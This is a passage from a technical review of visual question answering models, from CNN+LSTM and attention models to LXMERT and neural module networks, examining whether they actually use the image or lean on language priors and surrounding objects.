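Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, confirmed the difference on artificial data. The label depended on whether two vectors, one per input, pointed in broadly similar or opposite directions. A linear model on the concatenated features scored 52.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance, while a neural network with a hidden layer scored 99.0%.

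On real questions the gap is smaller but still large. *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines* (Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten, 2016) trained classifiers on Visual7W, whose questions each have four possible answers. With a softmax over 5,000 common answers, a linear classifier scored 42.6% and one with a hidden layer scored 52.2%. Hidden layers also helped an attention model in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017), where adding them to the classifier raised accuracy from 69.8% to 73.2% on CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes. But a hidden layer also lets the words of the question interact, so these gains may not all come from combining the question with the image.

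The 2015 model gives a closer comparison. When Agrawal and colleagues replaced the product with concatenation, overall accuracy fell from 57.75% to 56.80%. Almost all the loss was on yes/no and number questions:

| Model | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 78.41% | 34.68% | 30.03% |
| Image and question, concatenated | 78.49% | 35.08% | 43.19% |
| Image and question, multiplied | 80.50% | 36.77% | 43.08% |

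With concatenation, the image added almost nothing on yes/no questions, and with the product it added about two points. The two methods did equally well on the remaining questions. If the classifier had only one layer, the concatenated model was additive, and the result roughly matches the derivation. If it had hidden layers, the model could have combined the inputs but seems to have learned to do so very little on yes/no questions.

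To test whether a trained model uses such combinations, Hessel and Lee replace its scores with those of the closest additive model. They run the trained model on every test question paired with every test image. The new score for a pair is the question's average score over all images, plus the image's average over all questions, minus the overall average. They show that this is the additive approximation with the lowest squared error relative to the model's original scores.

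For LXMERT, a pretrained model that lets words and image regions interact through many layers, this lowered accuracy on VQA v2 from 70.3% to 40.5%, which shows that LXMERT was using the image and question together. The remaining accuracy was still well above the 23.4% scored by always giving the most common answer. Other additive models might score higher than 40.5%, because the method imitates LXMERT's scores rather than searching for the most accurate additive model. On seven other image-and-text tasks, which had not been balanced to require both inputs, Hessel and Lee often found little or no loss, even where the more flexible model had beaten a linear one. A model that can combine its inputs therefore does not necessarily do so.

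### One vector for the whole image

The CNN produces features for many positions in the image before it summarizes them. GoogLeNet averages them, so with N positions the image vector is x_v = (1/N) Σ_i x_i. This average does not record where anything was, and it can also fail to preserve which properties belong together. If some features measured color and others shape, a red car beside a blue bus would have the same average as a blue car beside a red bus. VGGNet uses fully connected layers instead of an average, so its vector can retain some information about position. But both models compute the same vector whatever the question, so any details it omits are unavailable when the question is processed.

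Pooling also means that every object can affect every answer. If we erase a vase from a photograph, the features at its positions change and so does the average. In iBOWIMG, the score of answer a then changes by m_a · Δx_v, where m_a is that answer's row of M_v and Δx_v is the change in the image vector. That amount is the same whether the question is about the vase, the shelf or the weather. The product gives the 2015 model some protection. With a single-layer classifier, its scores change by

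Δz_a = Σ_i W_ai q_i Δv_i

so if q_i is close to zero, a change in the i-th image feature has little effect. To ignore the vase completely, though, the question would have to suppress every feature that the vase affects, and some of those probably also carry information about the shelf. Agarwal and colleagues later measured how often such erasures change a CNN+LSTM model's answers.

A CNN+LSTM model can still rely mainly on the right part of the image. In *Towards Transparent AI Systems*, Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues (2016) used two methods to find which parts of the input mattered most to a model's answer. One was occlusion, which covers parts of the input and measures the effect. They found that models without attention sometimes relied on relevant image regions, and often on appropriate words. Zhou and colleagues' heat maps likewise highlighted the cellphone for the answer "texting"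 and the hot dog for the answer "hot dog". In iBOWIMG, however, the map for "hot dog" would be the same for any question about that picture. The map shows which part of the image supports an answer, not whether the model has found what the question asks about.

Better image features helped only a little. When Jabri and colleagues replaced AlexNet, an early CNN, with the much stronger ResNet-101, accuracy on Visual7W rose from 63.5% to 67.1%. They suggest that some concepts in the questions are missing from ImageNet, or that CNNs trained to recognize which objects are present capture too little else. On questions about colors and shapes, their best model scored about 57%, compared with 52% for a version without the image.

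### The 2016 tests of behavior

These limits concern what a model can represent. In 2016, Agrawal and colleagues tested what trained models did on VQA v1. Their CNN+LSTM model, the best 2015 design, scored 54.13% on the validation set after training on the training set alone. They compared it with the attention models HieCoAtt (57.02%) and MCB (60.36%).

#### Unfamiliar questions, images and answers

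How unfamiliar a test example is to a model can be measured by the average distance from its combined image-and-question vector, which enters the classifier, to the nearest vectors from the training examples. For the CNN+LSTM model, this distance had a correlation of −0.41 with accuracy, so the model did worse on less familiar examples. The correlation was similar for HieCoAtt (−0.42), but weak and not significant for MCB (−0.14).

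One question the model got wrong was "What type of reception is being attended?", to which the answer was "wedding". Its nearest neighbors included questions about exercise equipment and dessert. The three closest were at distances of about 15, compared with about 9 for examples the model got right.

A second measure compared the correct answer with the neighbors' correct answers, using word vectors that place words with similar meanings close together. Its correlations with accuracy were stronger, at −0.62 for both the CNN+LSTM model and HieCoAtt and −0.47 for MCB. In one example, the question was about the breed of a horse in a photograph, and the correct answer was "clydesdale". The training neighbors had almost the same question but the answer "brown", and the CNN+LSTM model answered "black and white".

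The distance of a test question and image from those in the training set identified 67.5% of the CNN+LSTM model's mistakes, and the distance of the correct answer from the training answers identified 74.2%. Only the first measure could serve as a warning in practice, because the second requires knowing the correct answer.

The correlations do not prove that unfamiliarity caused the mistakes, because unusual questions may also be harder. The comparison between models is also rough, because each has its own vector space and Agrawal and colleagues chose the number of neighbors for each (50, 15 and 1) that gave the strongest correlation.

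#### Partial questions

Given the image and only the first half of each question, the CNN+LSTM model gave the same answer as it did with the full question 40% of the time. Its accuracy was about 37%, which is 68% of its accuracy with full questions. With the image and no words, its accuracy was 24%.

| Model | Final answer after half the question | Share of final accuracy after half |
|---|---|---|
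| CNN+LSTM | 40% | 68% |
| HieCoAtt | 49% | 74% |
| MCB | 45% | 67% |

Both attention models converged on an answer early more often than the CNN+LSTM model did. On yes/no questions, HieCoAtt reached its final accuracy after the first few words, while the CNN+LSTM model needed at least 35% of the question. Weighting image regions evidently does not make a model use more of the question.

A model that settles on an answer early isn't always being hasty. As it read the first words of "What type of surface is the man standing on?", the model changed its answer from "umbrellas" to "shadow" to "kite". At "surface" it switched to "grass", which was correct, and it kept that answer to the end. The remaining words could have mattered if the man had been standing on something other than the main surface in the picture, but usually they don't. The test therefore groups questions whose later words are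 redundant with questions whose later words the model wrongly ignores.

Agrawal and colleagues also removed one part of speech at a time from the questions. Removing question words such as "what" and "how" changed the most answers overall, and removing pronouns changed the fewest. On yes/no questions, removing adjectives had the largest effect, probably because many of these questions ask about a property, as in "Is the cup empty?".

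A separate test of the CNN+LSTM model and HieCoAtt replaced either the question vector or the image vector with its average over the dataset. Restoring the real question changed about 40% more answers than restoring the real image. This is good evidence that the question influenced the output more, although some difference is expected even in an ideal model, because the question determines whether the answer should be a color, a number or a sport.

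#### The same question about different images

The last test checks most directly whether the models use the image. For each of the 263 questions that occur with at least 25 validation images, Agrawal and colleagues counted how often a model repeated its most common answer. The CNN+LSTM model gave the same answer for at least half the images on 56% of these questions, HieCoAtt on 42% and MCB on 40%. They take the first figure as a sign that the CNN+LSTM model picks the same answer regardless of the image, and they consider the attention models' lower figures promising.

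The threshold of one half is too low to support the first conclusion. If a model answers a question only with "yes" or "no", it must give one of those answers for at least half the images, so every such question counts as stable, even for a model that is always right. The difference between the models is more informative, since all three answered the same questions. But it did not hold for every type of question. HieCoAtt repeated its answers less than the CNN+LSTM model on number questions and more on yes/no questions.

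A model can also be right to give the same answer to a question across different images. The crowd workers tended to ask "What covers the ground?" only when the ground was covered in snow, so a model that always answers "snow" is usually right. On questions where a model gave its most common answer for between 50% and 55% of the images, the CNN+LSTM model's accuracy was 56%, slightly above its overall average, and MCB's was 73%, well above its average of 60%.

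A fairer test would compare how often the model repeats an answer with how often the correct answer repeats. Even that would not distinguish a model that always answers "snow" from one that recognizes snow. Doing so requires pictures in which something else covers the ground, or a test set such as VQA-CP, where the language prior is misleading.

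## Attention models and their reliance on surrounding objects

A CNN+LSTM model computes the same image vector for every question about an image. An attention model computes a new one for each question by taking a weighted average of the image's regions, with weights that depend on the question. With good weights, the vector for a question about a shelf would come mostly from the shelf and very little from the vases on it. But training rewards the model only for correct answers, whatever the weights, and the classifier also receives the question separately from the image.

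### How the question selects regions

*Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2015) describes an early attention model for VQA, the stacked attention network (SAN). The model takes image features from VGGNet's last pooling layer, where they still correspond to positions in the image. An image of 448 × 448 pixels yields a 14 × 14 grid of 196 regions, each with 512 features. A further layer converts the features of region i into a vector v_i of the same length as the question vector q.

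The model scores each region against the question, and softmax turns the scores into weights:

s_i = w · tanh(W_v v_i + W_q q + b)

p = softmax(s)

It then averages the regions with these weights and adds the question vector:

ṽ = Σ_i p_i v_i,  u = ṽ + q

Without the tanh, the question would add the same amount to every region's score. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the attention weights would be the same for every question.

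The last step is a sum, like the one that kept iBOWIMG from answering both "Is there a dog?" and "Is there a cat?", but here ṽ depends on the question. For the dog question, the model can weight dogs above background and background above cats. The average then describes an animal if the image contains a dog and background if it doesn't, so the classifier can answer "yes" in the first case and "no" in the second. The same works for cats, so attention lets the model answer both questions.

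SAN can repeat the process, using u instead of q as the query for a second set of weights. For "What are sitting in the basket on a bicycle?", the first layer spread its weights over the bicycle, the basket and the dogs in it, while the second layer put most of its weight on the dogs. Adding the second layer raised accuracy on a held-out part of VQA v1 from 56.9% to 57.6%, and a third layer brought no further gain.

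On the official test, SAN scored 58.7%, about one point more than the best CNN+LSTM model of 2015. It scored three points higher on questions whose answer was neither yes/no nor a number (46.1% against 43.1%) and about one point lower on yes/no questions (79.3% against 80.5%). Yang and colleagues suggest that yes/no answers depend so much on the question that better modeling of the image adds little.

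### When an irrelevant object disappears

Take a photograph with three regions, a surfboard, a person and the sea, and a question about the color of the surfboard. If the regions score 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Now someone erases the person, and the score of that region falls to 0. The weights become 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The surfboard's pixels, features and score are all the same as before, but the pooled vector has changed by about

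0.12 v₁ + (0.11 v₂′ − 0.24 v₂) + 0.02 v₃

where v₂′ describes whatever now fills the person's place. The weights have to add up to one, so a change in one score moves all of them.

In this example, the surfboard's share of attention rises, so the edit should strengthen the answer if anything. The answer could change if it had depended on the person, for example because people in the training data often stood next to white surfboards.

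Averaging over N regions gives each region a weight of 1/N, which is about 0.5% on SAN's grid. If the features of one region change by Δv and its score stays the same, the pooled vector changes by p_i Δv with attention, where p_i is the region's attention weight, and by Δv/N with averaging. Attention therefore makes the answer less sensitive to changes in regions with below-average weight and more sensitive to changes in the others. A model that has learned to put a large weight on rackets whenever a question contains "sport" depends on the racket far more than a model that averages. Regions with low weights can still affect the answer, because softmax never gives a region a weight of exactly zero and because each cell's features depend partly on the pixels around it.

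### The question's path around the image

SAN's classifier multiplies u by a matrix W, so before the constant term its answer scores are

W u = W q + W ṽ

The model's score for each answer is the sum of a question term and an image term, with one more image term if there is a second attention layer. The question term doesn't depend on the image, so it can raise the score for "tennis" on every question that begins "What sport is", wherever the attention weights fall.

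Kazemi and Elqursh (2017), in *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer*, built a similar model, usually called SAAA, which Agarwal and colleagues later chose as the attention model in their 2019 comparison. It takes 14 × 14 image features φ_l, with 2,048 numbers each, from a 152-layer ResNet. The question is the final state s of an LSTM. A small network F with one hidden layer receives s together with the features of one region and produces two scores, which lead to two separate sets of weights and two averages, called glimpses:

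α_c = softmax(F_c(s, φ₁), …, F_c(s, φ₁₉₆)),  x_c = Σ_l α_{c,l} φ_l,  for c = 1, 2

The classifier G, which also has a hidden layer, receives both glimpses and the question:

p(answer | image, question) = softmax G([x₁; x₂; s])

If G applied zero weight to x₁ and x₂, the model would be a blind LSTM, which uses only the question and could still learn the language prior. The training objective favors increasing these weights only to the extent that using the image lowers the loss.

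Designers can't simply remove the path from the question to the classifier, because attention only selects a place in the image. If it selects a bunch of bananas, the classifier still needs the question to determine whether to answer with their color or their number.

SAAA scored 60.95% on the VQA v1 validation set, and 57.72% when Kazemi and Elqursh replaced attention with plain averaging. Leaving the image features unnormalized lowered the score about twice as much, to 54.69%, although normalization had made almost no difference to the 2015 CNN+LSTM model. Using one attention glimpse worked as well as using two.

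Agarwal and colleagues made their CNN+LSTM model by removing the attention layers from a public implementation of SAAA, which makes the two models unusually comparable. On VQA v2, CNN+LSTM scored 53.3% and SAAA scored 61.1%, a gap of almost eight points. Kazemi and Elqursh had found a gap of three points on a different dataset. The larger gap may mean that the two models differed in something besides attention. When irrelevant objects were removed from the images, 7.9% of SAAA's answers changed, compared with 17.9% of CNN+LSTM's.

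### Detected objects instead of grid cells

A grid divides the image without regard to its contents, so one cell may hold half a dog and some carpet. Anderson, He and colleagues (2017), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*, replaced the cells with boxes from an object detector, Faster R-CNN. They trained the detector on Visual Genome, a collection of densely annotated photographs, to recognize 1,600 classes of object and 400 attributes such as colors. The detector returns up to 100 overlapping boxes per image, and the model, called UpDown, averages the features in each box into one vector of 2,048 numbers. UpDown answered "tennis" when asked about the soccer field behind a racket.

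UpDown weights the boxes much as SAAA weights cells, with one glimpse v̂. It then multiplies the question and the image number by number:

h = f_q(q) ⊙ f_v(v̂)

Here f_q and f_v are learned layers, and a classifier computes the answers from h. Even with the product, the model can still answer mostly from the question. The layer f_v includes constant terms, so training can make its output nearly the same for all images, and h then depends almost entirely on the question.

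A plain average can mix up the colors and shapes of the red car and the blue bus beside it. Object boxes help because a box around the car keeps "red" and "car" in one vector, and they stay together as long as most of the attention weight falls on that box. On the VQA v2 validation set, UpDown scored 63.2%, while the best grid version scored 59.4%. The largest relative gain was on number questions, from 37.7% to 42.8%.

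The detector had also learned from many more labels than the grid network, which had trained only on ImageNet. *In Defense of Grid Features for Visual Question Answering* (Jiang, Misra and colleagues, 2020) found that grid features with similar pretraining reach the same accuracy and run more than ten times as fast. Much of UpDown's advantage therefore probably came from the detector's training rather than its boxes.

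Attending to object boxes doesn't make a model ignore context either. When asked "What room are they in?" about one picture, UpDown put its attention weight on the stovetop and answered "kitchen". A person would reason the same way, since there is no better evidence of a room's type than its furniture. But nothing in the architecture distinguishes this use of a stove from the misleading use of a racket.

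### Attention among words and objects in LXMERT

In SAN, SAAA and UpDown, one question vector selects among regions that don't affect one another. *LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019) uses a transformer, a network made mostly of attention layers, in which every word and object can draw on all the others. It represents the image as 36 detected objects. Attention layers by themselves take no account of position, so each object's vector is the average of one vector computed from its features and another computed from the coordinates of its box.

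An attention layer updates a vector x from a set of vectors y_j:

α = softmax(score(x, y₁), score(x, y₂), …),  output = Σ_j α_j y_j

In self-attention, the query vector x is one of the context vectors y_j, so each word's vector is updated with information from the words, and each object's vector with information from the objects. In cross-attention, word vectors are updated with information from the objects, or object vectors with information from the words. LXMERT first runs nine self-attention layers on the words and five on the objects. It then runs five cross-modality layers, each applying cross-attention in both directions and then self-attention separately to the words and the objects. The classifier receives the final vector of a special marker placed before the first word.

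That marker is on the language side, and each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, so information from the words can reach the classifier with no contribution from the image. Erasing an object also has wider effects than in SAN. After five layers of self-attention, the surfboard's vector may already contain information about the person beside it, so erasing one object can change the vectors of all the other regions.

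Tan and Bansal pretrained LXMERT on 9.18 million image-sentence pairs. They trained it to predict hidden words and objects, classify whether a sentence matched an image, and answer questions. Some hidden words, such as "carrot" in one caption, are hard to predict without the image. The model reached 72.5% on the VQA v2 test, compared with 44.3% for a baseline that was given no image.

Tan and Bansal found that starting from the weights of BERT, a language model pretrained on text, gave a slightly worse result on their development set than starting from random weights (68.8% against 69.9%). They suggest that BERT could already fill in many words without the image, so training did less to teach it the connection between the two. Ahmed and colleagues later offered much the same explanation for vision-language models that make too little use of images.

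### Comparison with human attention

Checking whether a model attends to the right evidence requires a record of what that evidence is. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, showed crowd workers a blurred image, a question and its answer. The workers rubbed the mouse over the parts someone else would need to answer the question, and those parts became sharp. Other people scored 78.7% with the partly sharpened images and 80.0% with the originals, so the workers had sharpened most of what was needed.

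Das and colleagues reduced these maps and the models' attention maps to 14 × 14 cells, ranked the cells in each map and computed the correlation between the rankings. They also tested a saliency model, which predicts where people look in a picture when they haven't been asked a question about it.

| Map compared with the human maps | All validation maps | Only human maps not focused on the center |
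|---|---|---|
| SAN | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| HieCoAtt (question level) | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Saliency model | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Other people | 0.623 | not reported |

Although it didn't use the question, the saliency model did better than both attention models, mainly because photographers and questioners favor the middle of the picture. An artificial map that peaks at the center had a correlation of 0.458 with the human maps. When Das and colleagues removed every human map that correlated positively with this central map, the saliency model's correlation fell below zero. The attention models then had higher correlations than the saliency model, but were only just above chance.

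These correlations are a poor guide to how often a model finds the right object. Suppose a worker sharpens 10 of the 196 cells, and a model gives those 10 its highest weights. The other 186 cells are tied in the human map, and Das and colleagues break ties at random, so the correlation would be only about 0.15. If the worker had sharpened 50 cells and the model had matched them all, the correlation would be a little under 0.6. Still, people agreed with one another far better on the same measure, so the measure probably does not explain the whole gap between models and people.

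Newer models may do better. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that large vision-language models align with human goal-directed attention without being trained on eye movements. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025), Xing, Kuo and colleagues question comparing model attention with human attention, since networks often reach decisions by different mechanisms than people do. That is a fair objection to using human attention maps to explain a model, but the maps still show which parts of a picture are enough to answer the question.

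### Swapping the irrelevant objects

A more direct test changes the surroundings and checks whether the model's answer changes too. *SwapMix* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2022) does this with GQA, a dataset of photographs annotated with objects and, for each question, the reasoning steps that lead to the answer. Answering "What color is the statue in front of the trees?", for example, requires finding the trees, then the statue, then its color. Any object that doesn't appear in a question's steps counts as context.

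SwapMix replaces the feature vector of one context object with that of another object in the dataset, without changing the pixels. For each object, ten swaps change the class to a similar one, such as a bus to a car, and ten keep the class but change the attributes, such as a red bus to a yellow one. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the features of a tennis ball with those of a soccer ball, the answer to a question about the color of a woman's dress changed from "orange" to "white".

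Context reliance is the percentage of correctly answered questions for which at least one swap changes the answer. Effective accuracy is the percentage of all questions that the model answers correctly under every swap, so it equals accuracy × (1 − context reliance). The models tested were LXMERT and MCAN, an attention model that combines self-attention with question-guided attention to objects.

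| Model and training | Accuracy | Context reliance | Effective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAN, detector features | 70.6% | 45.1% | 38.8% |
| MCAN, detector features, trained with swaps | 61.0% | 26.9% | 44.6% |
| MCAN, perfect sight | 90.3% | 16.4% | 75.5% |
| MCAN, perfect sight, trained with swaps | 88.1% | 11.7% | 77.8% |
| LXMERT, detector features | 83.8% | 10.1% | 75.3% |
| LXMERT, perfect sight | 91.6% | 18.9% | 74.3% |

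The 45% figure counts a question if even one swap changes its answer, and an image with 20 context objects gets 400 swaps. If the swaps acted independently, a 0.15% chance of a change at each would be enough to produce 45%. Half as many swaps would then give about 26%, but Gupta and colleagues measured 38%, so the changes seem to be concentrated in a set of fragile questions. Some swaps were also unnatural, because the procedure used random classes when too few similar ones existed. Without these swaps, reliance was 40%.

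Swapping an object's feature vector is also not quite the same as replacing the object in the image. The detector's boxes overlap, so neighboring vectors can still contain traces of the old object, and the resulting combination of vectors may be unlike anything in the training data.

#### Perfect sight

Gupta and colleagues suspected that models rely on context because the detector's features are poor. In the "perfect sight" condition, they replaced those features with the annotated class, attributes and position of each object, in both training and testing. MCAN's context reliance fell from 45.1% to 16.4%, and swapping attributes alone changed only 3.7% of its correct answers. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, add that detector features often lack the information needed to answer a question. If the vector for a dress doesn't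 record its color well, a model can at best guess the color from the rest of the scene.

The two conditions disturb the input differently, however. Swapping one annotated color for another changes a single clean label, while swapping two detector vectors changes 2,048 numbers, many of them unrelated to color. Part of the improvement may come from this difference. Some reliance on surrounding objects remained even with perfect labels. When a blue signboard in the background became green, MCAN changed its answer about the color of a pair of shorts from "grey" to "green".

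LXMERT relied little on surrounding objects when it used detector features, but this is not good evidence that pretraining makes models robust. Gupta and colleagues note that its pretraining data included the GQA validation images. Its accuracy on those images was 83.8%, whereas Tan and Bansal had reported 60.3% on GQA's test set. With perfect sight, which removes at least part of this advantage, LXMERT was no more robust than MCAN.

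#### Training with swaps

As a remedy, Gupta and colleagues swapped each context object with a probability of one half during training, to make context a less reliable guide. MCAN's context reliance fell to 26.9% and its effective accuracy rose by almost six points, but its ordinary accuracy dropped by nine and a half. With perfect sight, ordinary accuracy dropped by only about two points, as one would expect if context had been making up for poor features. Gupta and colleagues regard effective accuracy as the better measure of understanding, but people using the model on ordinary photographs would notice the drop in ordinary accuracy. The remedy also requires annotations of which objects matter, and they tested it on the same kind of swap they used in training.

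### Why a sensible attention map is not enough

An attention map shows the weights p_i, but region i contributes p_i (W_a · v_i) to SAN's score for answer a, where W_a is that answer's row of W. Suppose the question is "What sport field is in the background?", and the field has a weight of 0.8 and a racket 0.1. If the field's features favor "soccer" over "tennis" by 1 and the racket's favor "tennis" over "soccer" by 10, the field contributes 0.8 in favor of "soccer" and the racket 1.0 in favor of "tennis", so the racket has more effect despite its smaller weight. The map also leaves out the question's own term, W_a · q. In LXMERT, self-attention has already mixed information between regions, so a large weight on the field could also bring in information about the racket.

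A model can also find the right region and misread it. When Yang and colleagues examined 100 of SAN's mistakes on COCO-QA, a dataset of questions made from image captions, attention was on the right region in 42% of them and on a wrong one in 22%. (In the rest, the model's answer was arguably acceptable or the label was wrong.)

Vision-language models can also attend to the right object and still answer incorrectly. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, on questions about whether an object is present. In about 15% of the sampled failures, the model's attention was concentrated on the right object, such as a chair, but it answered that the object was absent. In about 22% of the correct cases, attention was scattered, mostly on questions like "Is this a rainy day?", where scattered attention is reasonable. *Vision Language Models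 are Biased* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B could attend to the legs of a three-legged animal and still miscount them. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that models answer better, without further training, when the evidence their deeper layers already focus on is highlighted. This suggests that the models had located the evidence but not made full use of it.

Correcting the maps during training hasn't clearly succeeded either. Some methods train models to rely on regions that people marked, and the models become more accurate. But Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, got similar gains with random regions. They conclude that the extra training works by keeping the model from fitting the language prior too closely, not by directing it to the right evidence.

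To show that a model uses a region of an image, researchers have to change that region. Xing and colleagues search for the parts of an image whose removal most lowers the probability of the model's answer and whose restoration most raises it. They found cases where LLaVA-1.5 counted correctly while relying on irrelevant regions. *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich, Putze and Schultz, 2023) proposes a metric that requires both that the model identify the objects relevant to the question and that its answer depend on them.

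## Module networks and where shortcuts enter them

A module network assembles a different calculation for each question, whereas an attention model runs the same calculation every time and changes only the weights on the image regions. The modules are small neural networks, each meant for one job, such as finding an object or naming a color. Dividing the work could block some shortcuts, because each module receives only part of the question. But in several of these designs the rest of the question can still affect the answer without passing through the modules, and training doesn't ensure that a module does the job it is named for.

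### One question in three steps

The question "What color is the thing left of the cup?" needs three modules, which run from the inside out:

describe[color](shift[left](find[cup]))

| Module | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| find[cup] | Image features | A map with high values on the cup |
| shift[left] | That map and, in later versions, the image features | A map with high values to the left of the cup |
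| describe[color] | The second map and the image features | A score for each possible answer |

*Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2016) introduced the design, usually called NMN. An earlier version of the paper, *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (2015), calls the three modules attend, re-attend and classify. Other modules combine two attention maps, or use a map alone to determine whether something is present and how many there are.

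In the 2015 version, find[cup] slides weights that belong to the word "cup" across the CNN features. The shift module turns one map into another without using the image, so it can move attention to the left of the cup but cannot check whether anything is there. A later model, N2NMN, fixes this by giving the module the image features x and a vector t for the word "left" as well as the incoming map a:

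a′ = conv₂(conv₁(x) ⊙ W₁ Σ(a ⊙ x) ⊙ W₂ t)

Here conv₁ and conv₂ are small convolutional layers, and Σ sums over all positions. The sum describes whatever the incoming map covers. For computer-generated scenes, N2NMN adds each cell's coordinates to its features, so the sum also indicates roughly where the cup is. The describe module pools the features under the new map and multiplies them by a vector for "color":

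y = W₁(W₂ Σ(a ⊙ x) ⊙ W₃ t)

Each module has its own weight matrices. The training data contain only questions, images and answers, so find[cup] is trained without labels for the cup's location. Andreas and colleagues stress that the module names are a notational convenience. A module named for cats starts with random weights and learns to find cats only if that helps to produce correct answers.

### Four ways to choose and run the steps

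#### A parser

NMN uses an existing grammar parser to find the relations between the words in a question. Hand-written rules then keep the words closest to the question word, so "What color is the truck?" becomes color(truck). The innermost words become "find" modules. The outermost word becomes a module that measures a map for yes/no questions, or one that describes the image for all other questions.

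On the VQA v1 training set, this produced 66,549 different layouts from 1,995 modules, but none used more than four modules. For photographs, Andreas and colleagues left out the shift module. They checked 50 parses by hand and found that 80–90% of questions about simple properties were parsed correctly, while parses of longer questions often included irrelevant words. For example, "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" became be(people, likely).

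#### A learned layout policy

*Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017) replaced the parser with a network that learns to choose the layout. The model, N2NMN, uses one LSTM to read the question and another to write a sequence of module names. For the cup question it would write "find, relocate, describe". For each module, it also produces weights α_i over the question's words. The module receives t = Σ_i α_i w_i, where w_i is the vector for word i, so the same find module can search for cups or dogs, depending on t.

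Choosing a module is a discrete decision, so backpropagation cannot adjust it directly. N2NMN uses reinforcement learning, sampling layouts and making those with a low answer loss more likely. Trained from scratch on CLEVR, the model scored 69.0%, about the same as a stacked attention network (68.5%). On questions that compare an attribute of two objects, such as whether they have the same shape, it scored between 49% and 54%, close to guessing. Overall accuracy rose to 78.9% when the model first learned to imitate "expert" layouts, which Hu and colleagues derived from CLEVR's annotations, and to 83.7% when it then explored other layouts.

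#### A soft mixture of modules with a stack

*Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018) presents SNMN, a model that runs every module at every step and averages the results instead of choosing just one module. Agarwal and colleagues chose SNMN as the module network in their 2019 comparison.

A controller decides how much each module counts. A bidirectional LSTM, which reads the question both forwards and backwards, produces a vector h_s for each word s and a vector q for the whole question. At step t, the controller computes

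u = W₂[W₁⁽ᵗ⁾ q + b₁; c_{t−1}] + b₂

w⁽ᵗ⁾ = softmax(MLP(u))

α_{t,s} = softmax_s(W₃(u ⊙ h_s)),  c_t = Σ_s α_{t,s} h_s

where MLP is a small network. The vector w⁽ᵗ⁾ holds one weight per module, and c_t is the text that the modules receive at this step.

The modules pass maps to one another through a stack, which works like a pile of plates where only the top one is accessible. It consists of L slots A₁, …, A_L and a pointer p, a vector with 1 at the top slot and 0 elsewhere. To add a map z, a module moves the pointer up one slot and writes

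A_i ← A_i (1 − p_i) + z p_i

To take a map off, it reads z = Σ_i A_i p_i and moves the pointer down. Each module m does this on its own copy of the stack, which gives A_m and p_m, and the model then averages the copies:

A⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Σ_m w_m⁽ᵗ⁾ A_m⁽ᵗ⁾,  p⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = softmax(Σ_m w_m⁽ᵗ⁾ p_m⁽ᵗ⁾)

For the cup question, the find module should dominate the first step and leave a map of the cup on the stack. The shift module replaces it with a map of the area to the left, and the answer module takes that map and scores the answers. The final scores are a weighted sum over all steps and over the two modules that produce answers:

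y = Σ_t Σ_{m ∈ {Answer, Compare}} w_m⁽ᵗ⁾ y_m⁽ᵗ⁾

Every operation in SNMN is differentiable, so ordinary backpropagation can train the whole model. SNMN scored 93.0% on CLEVR without expert layouts and 96.5% with them. Some of its lead over N2NMN probably came from better image features, since it used ResNet-101 and N2NMN used VGG-16. After training, even without expert layouts, the average entropy of the module weights corresponds to over 98% of the weight on one module.

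Expert layouts made no real difference on photographs. On VQA v2, SNMN scored 64.0% with them and 64.1% without.

#### Symbolic steps over a table of objects

*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) replaces the neural modules with ordinary program steps. This makes its model, NS-VQA, a neuro-symbolic model, one that separates recognizing objects from a program that reasons over them. Suppose the recognition network has turned a picture into this table:

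| Object | Color | Horizontal position |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl | Blue | 3 |
| Cup | White | 5 |
| Spoon | Gray | 8 |

The program selects the row for the cup, reads its position (5), keeps the rows with a smaller position and returns the color of the one that remains, blue. These steps have no learned weights, so no shortcut can form in them. But the program can only use what is in the table. A question about whether the cup is chipped would need another column, and if the recognition network has labeled the bowl incorrectly, the program will use the wrong label.

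#### MAC and NSCL

MAC (Hudson and Manning, 2018) has less structure than SNMN. It attends to the words and the image over a fixed number of steps, 12 by default, and updates a memory at each step. Every step uses the same unit, so there are no separate modules for finding or comparing. It still scored 98.9% on CLEVR, more than SNMN. NSCL (the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, by Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) lies between SNMN and NS-VQA. It runs a symbolic program over learned object vectors, and gives each object a probability of matching a concept like "cup" instead of a fixed label. It learns these concepts from questions and answers, without labels for the objects.

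### Why composition might block shortcuts

The networks for "What color is the banana?" and "What color is the cup?" both end with the describe module. If that module receives only the word "color", the rest of the question can affect the answer only through the map. The module therefore cannot raise the score of "yellow" just because the question mentions a banana, whereas a CNN+LSTM model can. Objects that the map does not highlight should also have little effect, because their features have almost no weight in the sum.

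Reusing modules should also help. The find module receives the word "cup" in questions about whether there is a cup, what color it is and what stands beside it. If the module found tables instead, the network might often be right about whether there is a cup, but it would usually be wrong about the color. Training on all these questions together therefore favors a module that finds cups.

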